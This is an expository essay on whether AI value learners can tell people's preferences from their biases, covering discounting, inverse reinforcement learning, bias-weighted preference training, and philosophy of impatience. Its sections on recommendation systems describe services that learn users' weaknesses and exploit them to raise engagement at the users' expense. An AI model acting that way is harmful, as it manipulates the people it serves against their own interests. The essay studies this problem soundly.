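Economists ran into a narrower version of the problem in the 1990s, when they tried to estimate how much people care about the future. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe someone who repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, each of which brings some utility now and affects what is possible later. The person multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor, so a factor of 0.95 means that utility next year counts for 95% as much as utility today.

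These models usually assume that people choose optimally, given their utilities, beliefs and discount factor. Even though this assumption fixes the planner, behaviour does not reveal the discount factor.

The saver's first choice, $500 today over $550 in a year, fits different discount factors depending on how utility relates to money. If utility is proportional to money, the choice implies a discount factor below 500/550, or about 0.91. But if each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, the discount factor can be higher. For example, if the utility of a sum is its square root, the $500 is worth 22.36 and the $550 is worth 23.45. A saver with a discount factor of 0.95 then values the later payment at 0.95 × 23.45, or 22.28, and also takes the $500.

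Observing more choices does not remove the ambiguity unless the economist also restricts the utilities. John Rust showed this in 1994, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows exactly what else the economist must assume. The economist can pick any discount factor, any distribution for the random influences on choice, and any present and future utilities for one reference action, and exactly one set of utilities for the other actions will then reproduce the observed behaviour. As an extreme case, the paper cites Charles Manski's proof that any model of someone who plans ahead has an equivalent in which the person does not care about the future (a discount factor of zero).

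By the formula in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy in a problem with 10 situations and two actions consists of 10 numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it consist of 211 unknowns. Rawat and Rust also give a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly: the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. It closely resembles the greedy pair. They warn that two reward functions which fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. This is a serious problem for an assistant, since opening a new kind of account for the saver changes the saver's environment.

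Choices alone also cannot show whether a person is present-biased. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) uses two numbers to describe how a person discounts the future, an ordinary discount factor and a present-bias factor that reduces the weight of everything after the present. A present-bias factor of 1 means no present bias. The paper proves that for any values of the two factors, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the person's choices, so a model without present bias always fits as well as a model with it. Those utilities may look odd, since they can vary with the date and the situation, but the person's behaviour cannot rule them out.

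*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) reports that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. A better method is to look for something that changes the future without changing the present. If a bank announces a higher interest rate for next year, waiting becomes more attractive, but $500 today is as useful as before, so the saver's response helps reveal how patient they are. The same paper proves that assuming something affects only the future narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, though not always to one. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that assumptions from economic theory can also identify the discount factor, for example that payoffs rise with some quantity, or rise by less and less.

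Present bias is harder to estimate than ordinary discounting. Abbring and colleagues found that data can give a precise estimate of the product of the present-bias factor and the discount factor, but only rough estimates of each. A product of 0.9 could mean a present-bias factor of 0.9 and no other discounting, or a discount factor of 0.9 and no present bias. They recommend using reversals like the saver's instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for machine learning. When people discount at a rate that changes with the delay, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about the reward function to determine which policy is best for them.

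Most of the economists' restrictions are mild. Few people would dispute, for example, that more money is better than less. But an economist could use these restrictions to accurately measure the saver's present-bias factor as 0.8 and still not know whether that figure describes what the saver values or a fault in how the saver chooses.

### When the observer does not know the world

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner knows the environment perfectly, whereas Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who sees which options a user picks but not how they turn out.

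A hypothetical user chooses each month between two funds. One gains value in 60% of months and the other in 40%, which the user has to learn from experience. The user revises beliefs correctly after each result, then draws a plausible success rate for each fund from those beliefs and picks the fund with the higher draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The user's only fault is perceiving half of all losing months as gains. The better fund therefore seems to gain in 60% + 20% = 80% of months, and the worse one in 40% + 30% = 70%.

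Imagine a second user who perceives everything correctly and whose funds really do gain in 80% and 70% of months. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to have any given series of experiences, and so equally likely to make any given series of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove this for every fixed distortion of this type and for any number of choices. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely will still think so after watching for years. In simulations with up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers did no better than chance.

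Some fixed distortions are much worse than over-optimism. A user who mistakes every gain for a loss, and every loss for a gain, will drift towards the worse fund and behave exactly like a user who sees gains and losses correctly in a world where that fund is the better one. This case closely resembles the twin who wants the opposite, except that the world is reversed instead of the wants.

The proof assumes that the observer can't see the payoffs. Biechy and colleagues also simulated an observer who could see them, and that observer gradually worked out which user was which. An assistant that manages money would often be in this position, because it can look up how a fund performed, but nobody publishes similar records for friendships or careers.

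An observer who can intervene may also do better, depending on the distortion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the model, the more confident a user with this bias is that an option is good, the less likely they are to register a failure. The observer can make one option fail many times in a row. A clear-sighted user soon abandons it, while a user with confirmation bias overlooks the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both users start out confident enough in the option, the observer can tell them apart with arbitrarily little error by forcing enough failures. In their simulations, 16 failures in a row produced 90% separation between the two users' choices. A gentler version, which waits for the user to pick the option, took 27 rounds.

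The same test can fail for a fixed distortion. A user who overlooks some gains but recognises every loss sees forced losses just as the clear-sighted user does, so the observer learns nothing from the test. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for fixed distortions that hide some losses, as in the example of the funds. Extra weight on the present seems closer to a fixed distortion than to confirmation bias, since it does not obviously depend on what the saver believes about the payments. Their positive result is therefore of limited help with the saver.

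Even where intervention works, it compares two candidate users who both want gains and revise their beliefs correctly. Someone who stays with a failing fund out of loyalty to its manager matches neither. A policy includes what a person would do under every possible intervention, so Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem also covers those responses. Biechy and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only within the models they assume, and that habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals might explain what real people do. They also consider 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use and would prohibit fabricated outcomes.

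### Evidence from inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the same action can fit opposite desires. Alice holds two kings, and the cards she shares with her opponent, Bob, include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he will probably win. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

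If Alice were a computer program, her code could settle the question. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. Another would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Both programs call, but reading their code shows which one is written to win money.

This works only if the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no such labels. A later post on the same hand, *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, suggests that brain scans could help, because they show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts. In an online comment, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

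The saver is a harder case than Alice. Alice's two possible programs use different information, so examining her internal workings can distinguish them. But the rational saver who values the present and the patient saver with a biased planner could both run the same program, which adds 100 to any sum available immediately and picks the larger total. A neuroscientist who found that step in the saver's brain would learn how present bias works, but not whether the 100 is part of what the saver wants or an error in the saver's planning.

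Asking the saver does not avoid the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's framework treats speech as one more kind of action. The policy already includes everything the saver would say, and a planner that ignores its input can produce the remark "I wish I had waited" as easily as it produces a withdrawal. To treat the remark as evidence, a learner has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. This assumption is reasonable, and some proposals for value learners start from something like it, but it cannot be derived from observed behaviour. Such reports are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

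### How people manage to read one another

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, because the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. The agreement therefore does not prove, as a critic could claim, that the problem has a solution. For example, Alice's friends could find out what she wants by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. But they would be assuming that she pursues her aims fairly competently, which the theorem does not allow a learner to assume.

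These assumptions are easier to notice if we imagine someone who lacks them. A commenter on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* imagines aliens who take human choices at face value. They would conclude that people do not want to be rich, because people pass up so many chances to make a profit. Someone suggests in reply that a person who takes an opportunity once it is pointed out probably had not noticed it before, but concedes that working out what a person has noticed could be very difficult.

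People are usually able to work out what others want, which is good evidence that workable assumptions exist, and engineers could try to build them into a value learner. But this success is weaker evidence about shared tendencies, because people mostly test their readings of others against what those others do next. A friend who thinks the saver enjoys having money now will predict the same withdrawal as a friend who thinks the saver is weak-willed. People's assumptions also agree less here than they do about hunger or pain. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and economists who have studied savers for decades still disagree about the $500.

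## What do existing learning systems assume about shared tendencies?

Developers of value learners have to supply the kind of assumptions that people use to interpret one another's behavior. They rarely present these assumptions as a view on whether impatience or caution is a mistake. But a shared tendency has to be modeled in either the reward function or the planner, and with most methods developers decide which before the system observes any choices.

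### Treating every pattern as a want

Learning systems that assume noisy rationality allow only random errors in the planner, so they attribute any systematic tendency to the reward function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a learner that allows only for random errors cannot represent this tendency and may infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

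Evans and colleagues give a similar example with their walker who is tempted by doughnuts. On two of three trips, the walker eats at a doughnut shop. On the other, the walker takes a long detour around the most tempting shop to reach the vegetarian café. A noisily rational learner infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and can explain the detour only as a random error.

### Writing the error in by hand

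*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers have tried to improve on this either by adding human failings to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. Evans and colleagues added the failings by hand. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, multiplying the utility of anything *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. This factor falls steeply at first and then flattens, which produces reversals like the saver's. The learner estimates *k* and the utilities together, but treats only the utilities as the person's preferences. After the three trips, it estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker prefers the café.

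The model has no utility term for discounting, so however steep the discounting is, the learner can never infer that the walker wants it. Evans and colleagues therefore assume in advance that the extra weight on the present is an error. They checked their model by showing the same trips to 50 people, of whom 54% (±7 points) thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to half to support either reading. Even a large majority would only have shown that most people share the assumption built into the model.

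Even if the assumption is right and the learner knows exactly how steeply the person discounts, it may still be unable to correct the error. Skalse and Abate describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit of exercise, one step after that, has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0. The person multiplies a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *t*), so before joining, the plan to join and exercise looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

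The person's next step depends on self-knowledge. A naive planner joins without foreseeing the change of mind, and never exercises. A sophisticated planner foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute planner joins and exercises regardless. The learner therefore has to assume one of these types as well as a discount curve.

A naive planner who wants to be fit can behave the same way as another who merely enjoys belonging to a gym. The second person's rewards are invented here to match the first person's behaviour.

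| | Wants to be fit | Enjoys belonging |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| At the desk, joining looks better than going home by | 1 | 1 |
| After joining, exercising looks worse than going home by | 1 | 1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

Both people face the same gaps at each decision, so in a noisy model even their random slips are equally frequent. An assistant that removes the discounting as an error should get the first person to exercise and leave the second alone, but it cannot tell from their behaviour which is which. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment when the learner is meant to plan with a different next-step discount from the person's. An assistant has to resolve the ambiguity to correct the person's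 choices but not to copy them, so it needs more information to correct a tendency than to go along with it.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Nobody knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards, and published estimates of the rate vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the learner's model of the person is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the learner assumes even a very slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

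For example, suppose a reward function includes a penalty of 950 for entering a situation and a reward of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.95 cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes them. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.96, the pair has a net value of 10. If both amounts were 1,000 times larger, the net value would be 10,000, enough to outweigh everything else the person cares about.

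These are worst cases. A learner that ruled out such odd reward functions could do better, as long as it didn't also rule out the true one. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether the same result holds for hyperbolic discounting. They do find that a learner with the wrong value of β, the rationality parameter in the noisy formula, still ranks every policy correctly if it uses the same value throughout. β therefore matters least in this respect, although engineers use it more often than any other setting to allow for human irrationality.

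### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the data contained. They tested it on simulated demonstrators moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping into a bad square. The full set of twelve also included an optimal demonstrator and a noisy version of each type.

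The network could not learn both how a demonstrator plans and what the demonstrator wants without help. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this doesn't rule out a twin who acts identically and wants the opposite, so they tried helping the network in two ways. In one version, they gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, so that it could learn how the demonstrator planned before inferring the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the other, they gave it no true rewards, but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust the planner and the rewards together.

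They scored each version by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The average was 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% with the near-rational start. Training the same network on the assumption of noisy rationality gave 79.7%, and training it on the assumption of perfect rationality gave 67.0%.

Without either kind of help, the score was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if the inferred rewards had little to do with what any of them wanted. Yet this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-rational start. A developer who chose among these systems by how well they predicted actions would have picked the one that had learned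 almost nothing about the rewards.

Both kinds of help are normative assumptions. To tell the system the true rewards in 7,000 of the saver's decisions, someone would already have to know whether the saver values having money sooner. The near-rational start assumes that people mostly get what they want, which is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a modest, persistent preference for early money is something people value or an error in pursuing what they value. The simulation had a right answer because the researchers had programmed the rewards and the biases separately.

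Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning a demonstrator's biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as a planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, and the learned planners scored about 87%. They recommended a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and building in known facts about human biases.

Researchers still build facts about shared tendencies into learning systems by hand. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number changes with the situation. Their model correctly predicted 64.7% of the actions of people crossing a simulated road, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and it also did better on a driving task. The rewards it inferred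 were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come from a better account of planning. The model treats short foresight as a limit on planning, so it could not infer instead that a pedestrian cares less about what happens later.

### Giving biased answers less weight

Because Horter and colleagues lower β only for comparisons that look biased, Skalse and Abate's reassuring result about β doesn't apply to their method. Uneven weights can change which answers the system ranks higher, and that is the purpose of the method. The formula is

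β = logistic(*s* × (θ − *D*))

where *D* is the probability of bias, as estimated by the language model that acts as judge. The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to 0.5, and *s* sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and *s* was 30, so a comparison with a *D* of 0.2 got a β of about 0.998, and one with a *D* of 0.6 got about 0.002. The system learns almost nothing from the second comparison.

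The judge considers the answer the person chose as well as whether the question invites a bias. One of Horter and colleagues' examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An answer that avoids this error is unusually good evidence, and the method keeps it at full weight. When they tried judging only the question, the benefit vanished.

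The researchers used two sets of test questions. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and neglect of sample size. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. All the feedback came from simulated human judges, who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

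On CogBias, a model trained on this feedback with β fixed at 1 chose the correct answer 1.8% of the time. The same model scored 42.4% before this training and 67.6% when trained with the adjusted β. On BRU, it scored 49.2% with the adjusted β and roughly 10% with a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions and the improvement over the model before this training was not statistically significant. When the simulated judges chose the biased answer five times as often as the correct one, the CogBias score fell to 53.5%. Scores on a test of general truthfulness did not fall significantly.

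The method works for biases that the judge can detect. Scores rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and by no more than one point for the four where its accuracy was little better than chance.

Horter and colleagues also used correct answers to write the pairs, to choose θ and *s*, and to reverse the judge's verdicts on biases that it tended to get backwards. Logic or probability supplies such answers for the Linda problem and the gambler's fallacy, but not for discounting or status concern. In CogBias, the "correct" answer is whichever option scores as least biased on the dataset's own measure. If the supposed bias were a preference for getting money sooner, the "correct" answer would be the option that someone had decided in advance to call patient.

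In the experiments, a quarter or a sixth of the comparisons still favoured the correct answer, and the model could learn from those. If everyone showed the tendency in every comparison, and the judge flagged it each time, the system would have almost nothing to learn from on that point.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence of correcting people's answers to the Linda problem, but it is much weaker for discounting, where the experiments show how people discount but not that doing so is irrational.

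### Building the tendency into training

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) design a training objective around prospect theory. Their method needs only a label marking each answer as good or bad. It measures how much training has raised the model's probability of giving an answer, treats this as a gain or loss from a reference point, and passes it through an S-shaped curve on which further gains or losses count for less and less. They also prove that two popular earlier objectives belong to the same broad family, so developers may have been building in human-like attitudes to risk without intending to.

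When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, which represents indifference to risk, the model's score fell from 52.6 to 6.1 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 42.0 on school mathematics. Other developers have taken up the method, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

This success isn't evidence that people's attitudes to risk are values, because maths scores don't measure whether a model respects what people want. One explanation Ethayarajh and colleagues offer is that a flattening curve makes training ignore extreme examples, many of which may be mislabelled. They also use prospect theory selectively. The median person in the original experiments gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, but KTO weights them equally by default. For most tasks they recommend giving gains 1 to 1.5 times the total weight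 of losses, whereas loss aversion would give losses more weight.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would rather start from explicit axioms than train systems on observed behaviour before release, on the grounds that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles and bad at following them. This at least lets others inspect the normative assumption. But an axiom that requires consistency would not settle which of the saver's two choices was wrong, or whether the worker is wrong to care about rank.

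### When systems treat impulse as value

Social media recommendation systems are the most widely used value learners of this kind, and many of them treat whatever holds a user's attention as what the user wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

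In their model, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control of each user. While the forward-looking self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it, and it gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. Once the interest ends, the user can leave only when the impulsive self lets go, and that self moves on to another item with probability *p*. Adding up the two phases gives

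expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here is what happens if *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as users will bear | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
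| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. If the platform keeps increasing *p*, engagement rises until the expected benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point the forward-looking self stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's heaviest users sometimes quit abruptly. They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm can occur even without greed.

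Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. Their model therefore shows how much damage a platform can do if impulse is an error, but it doesn't show that impulse is an error. Someone who thinks happiness lies in the moment would give the impulsive self's enjoyment some weight as a benefit.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered comparison of Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. This is good evidence that what holds people's attention can differ from what they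 say they want.

Milli and colleagues also examined ranking posts by users' stated preferences. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the feed may also have reinforced views that users already held. Preferring views one agrees with is also a widespread tendency, and the platform would have to decide whether to correct it.

### Choosing when the answer is uncertain

A system that overrides a tendency can also do harm, so a designer who is unsure has to compare the two risks. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that some tendency is an error. Respecting it costs the person 100 if it is an error, and overriding it costs 200 if it is a value. The expected costs are

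respecting it: 0.6 × 100 = 60

correcting it: 0.4 × 200 = 80

The system should leave the tendency alone, even though it is more likely than not to be an error. With these losses, correcting it is better only when the chance of error exceeds two thirds. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be one half.

Milder options can be better than both. Suppose that asking the saver to confirm a withdrawal the next day halves the loss from an error, to 50, but the delay causes a loss of 20 if the saver really wants the money. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38.

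This arithmetic makes the assumptions explicit, but they have to come from elsewhere. Behaviour alone cannot establish the 0.6 probability that the tendency is an error, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The losses are also hard to compare, because the 100 measures harm on the view that the tendency is an error and the 200 measures harm on the view that it is a value. Nor does the risk average out across users when they share the tendency. If the 0.6 refers to the tendency as a whole, a system that corrects it for a million savers has a 40% chance of wronging all of them.

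Another drawback of correction is that the system has to know people's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit the user's irrationalities. The user is more likely to finish a video that closely matches both, but only the match with preferences benefits the user.

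Users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a service that knew everything about them and aimed only at completed views, but their average reward was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. When a service always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% of its videos but had an average reward of about +3. Among the services that started with partial knowledge and aimed at completed views, the one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm, but it grew more harmful as it learned the user's irrationalities from what they watched.

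Gorman and Armstrong built the harm into the simulation by assuming that users get nothing from the features that exploit them, and the result depends on the service's objective as well as its information. Still, an assistant protecting the saver would use the same model of human weakness that a seller of expensive loans would want. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases first and then inferring their values from behaviour. They accept that this requires normative assumptions, and think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand.

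## Is favouring the present an error?

A value learner needs normative assumptions, including one about whether impatience is an error. Economists split impatience into two parts, and many consider only one of them an error.

### Steady impatience and present bias

Under exponential discounting, a person multiplies the value of anything *t* years away by δ^*t*, where δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. Each further year cuts the weight by the same proportion. A saver with a δ of 0.9 values $550 in 12 months at 0.9 × 550 = 495, and so takes $500 today instead. If both payments are delayed by a year, the saver compares 0.9 × 500 = 450 with 0.81 × 550 = 445.5 and again chooses the earlier one. This saver is impatient but never plans to wait, and so has no such plan to abandon.

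O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a model with a second number, the present-bias factor β (which has nothing to do with the rationality parameter of the same name). Whatever happens now keeps its full weight, and everything at a later date gets a weight of β × δ^*t*. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1. This saver has no steady impatience at all, yet reverses the plan:

| When the saver chooses | Options | Value of the $500 | Value of the $550 | Choice |
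|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today or in 12 months | 500 | 0.7 × 550 = 385 | $500 |
| Today | In 12 or 24 months | 0.7 × 500 = 350 | 0.7 × 550 = 385 | $550 |
| 12 months later | The same two payments | 500 | 0.7 × 550 = 385 | $500 |

Cheung (2024) distinguishes present bias from diminishing impatience, in which the discount rate falls gradually as rewards get further away. Someone with diminishing impatience can switch to the smaller reward well before it is due, whereas in the two-number model people switch only when the smaller reward is available immediately.

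Economists commonly treat δ as a matter of taste and a β below 1 as a failure of self-control. Philosophers have been more critical of δ than economists have.

### Does it matter when something happens?

Pure time preference means caring less about a good only because it comes later, after allowing for risk, inflation and changes in income. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason requires equal concern for every part of one's life. John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but explicitly endorsed this view, which *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* calls a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

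Ramsey was working out how much a nation should save, and many of the later enjoyments from that saving belong to other people. Mogensen reports in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree society should have no pure time preference, though he suspects they have neglected people's reasons for favouring those they have a special relationship with. Neither side of that debate settles the case of the saver who takes the $500, because that choice deprives nobody else.

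Pigou's explanation does apply to the saver. If impatience comes from seeing the future poorly, it is an error about the facts, and an assistant could correct it without questioning anyone's aims. But this explanation is an empirical claim, and it would not apply to someone who sees the future clearly and still prefers what comes sooner.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines such a person and calls him Proximus. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. He will often put off a mild pain even though the delay makes it much worse. Parfit thinks the best objection to Proximus is that a pain hurts no less for coming later. But people who think each of us rationally ought to pursue our own interests cannot use this objection. They care less about a pain if someone else will feel it, even though it hurts no less. If they may consider who will suffer,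 they need a further argument for why Proximus may not consider when. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's pain equally, can still use the objection, but few savers or financial advisers live by that standard.

Parfit then describes a patient who wakes up in a hospital where a drug removes memories of painful operations. The patient doesn't know whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, even though that means a life with nine more hours of pain. If this hope is reasonable, timing can matter after all. A critic might answer that worrying about the past is pointless because nobody can affect it. But prisoners who know they will be tortured this afternoon can't affect that either, and they would still be greatly relieved once it was over.

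These cases leave the critic without an obvious general rule against caring about timing. They don't show that caring about nearness is reasonable, because one could conclude that the patient's hope is irrational too. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2024) finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

Parfit also gives an example in which behaviour hides the bias. A patient can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for one that is half as painful, and cares only half as much about pain a year away. The pain of the later treatment therefore matters a quarter as much to the patient as the pain of the present one. The patient may still choose the more painful treatment now to avoid a year of dread, and an observer could easily mistake this choice for indifference to timing.

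### Weaker ties to a later self

Another defence of impatience is that people have less in common with their distant future selves, and so have less reason to provide for them. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, regards this as roughly the best justification. The standard version gives two grounds for caring about one's future. One is connectedness, the direct links such as memories and intentions, which fade. The other is continuity, an unbroken chain of overlapping links, which can last a lifetime. Ahmed argues that appealing to both can justify only a kind of discounting that others could exploit.

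Suppose that continuity accounts for a constant 0.8 of the saver's concern, and that direct connections account for another 0.2 today but half as much with each year that passes. The weights are then 1 today, 0.9 in 12 months and 0.85 in 24 months. The saver prefers $500 today to $550 in 12 months (500 against 0.9 × 550 = 495), but prefers $550 in 24 months to $500 in 12 months (0.85 × 550 = 467.5 against 0.9 × 500 = 450). These are the same choices the present-biased saver makes. A dealer could charge the saver $4 to swap $500 in 12 months for $550 in 24 months, and another $4 to swap back once the 12 months are up. The saver would find each trade attractive when it was offered, but would end up $8 worse off than if they had made neither.

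A saver who foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, so the exploitation depends on poor foresight as well as on how the saver weights present and future rewards. People's fading ties to their future selves are also a weak defence of strong present bias. A β of 0.7 cuts the value of everything that isn't immediate by 30%. If "immediate" means today, the full cut already applies to next week, and nobody changes that much in a week.

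The usual position in economics, that steady impatience is acceptable but reversals are mistakes, is harder to defend than it looks. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that anyone who allows people to favour the near future should also allow them to do so inconsistently. This seems right about aims, because if nearness may count at all, it is not clear why value has to fall by the same proportion with each equal delay. Discounting at a constant rate has the practical advantage of protecting people from traders who would exploit their reversals, though this is not a strong reason for people who rarely meet such traders.

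### When impatience is caution

Nobody objects to discounting a payment that might never arrive. If a promise has a constant, known chance of failing each year, the chance that it survives falls by the same proportion each year, and a cautious person will discount exponentially. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the risk is constant but unknown. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of losing the reward, and let *f*(λ) describe how likely the person thinks each rate is. The chance that a reward survives a delay of *t* is then an average over the possible rates:

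∫ *f*(λ) e^(−λ*t*) dλ

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* shows that this average is exactly 1/(1 + *kt*), the hyperbolic formula, for a suitable *f*. One suitable choice is *f*(λ) = (1/*k*)e^(−λ/*k*), which makes low risks the most likely and the average risk equal to *k*. The integral is then (1/*k*)/(1/*k* + *t*), which simplifies to 1/(1 + *kt*). A promise that survives the first year is probably one of the safer ones, so the second year of waiting adds less risk than the first.

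For example, a saver might think there is an 80% chance that a bank is completely safe and a 20% chance that it is shaky, with a 50% chance of collapsing each year. The chance of payment is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 after 12 months and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 after 24. These are the same weights that fading ties produced, and they lead to the same choices between $500 and $550, but this saver has no preference about time.

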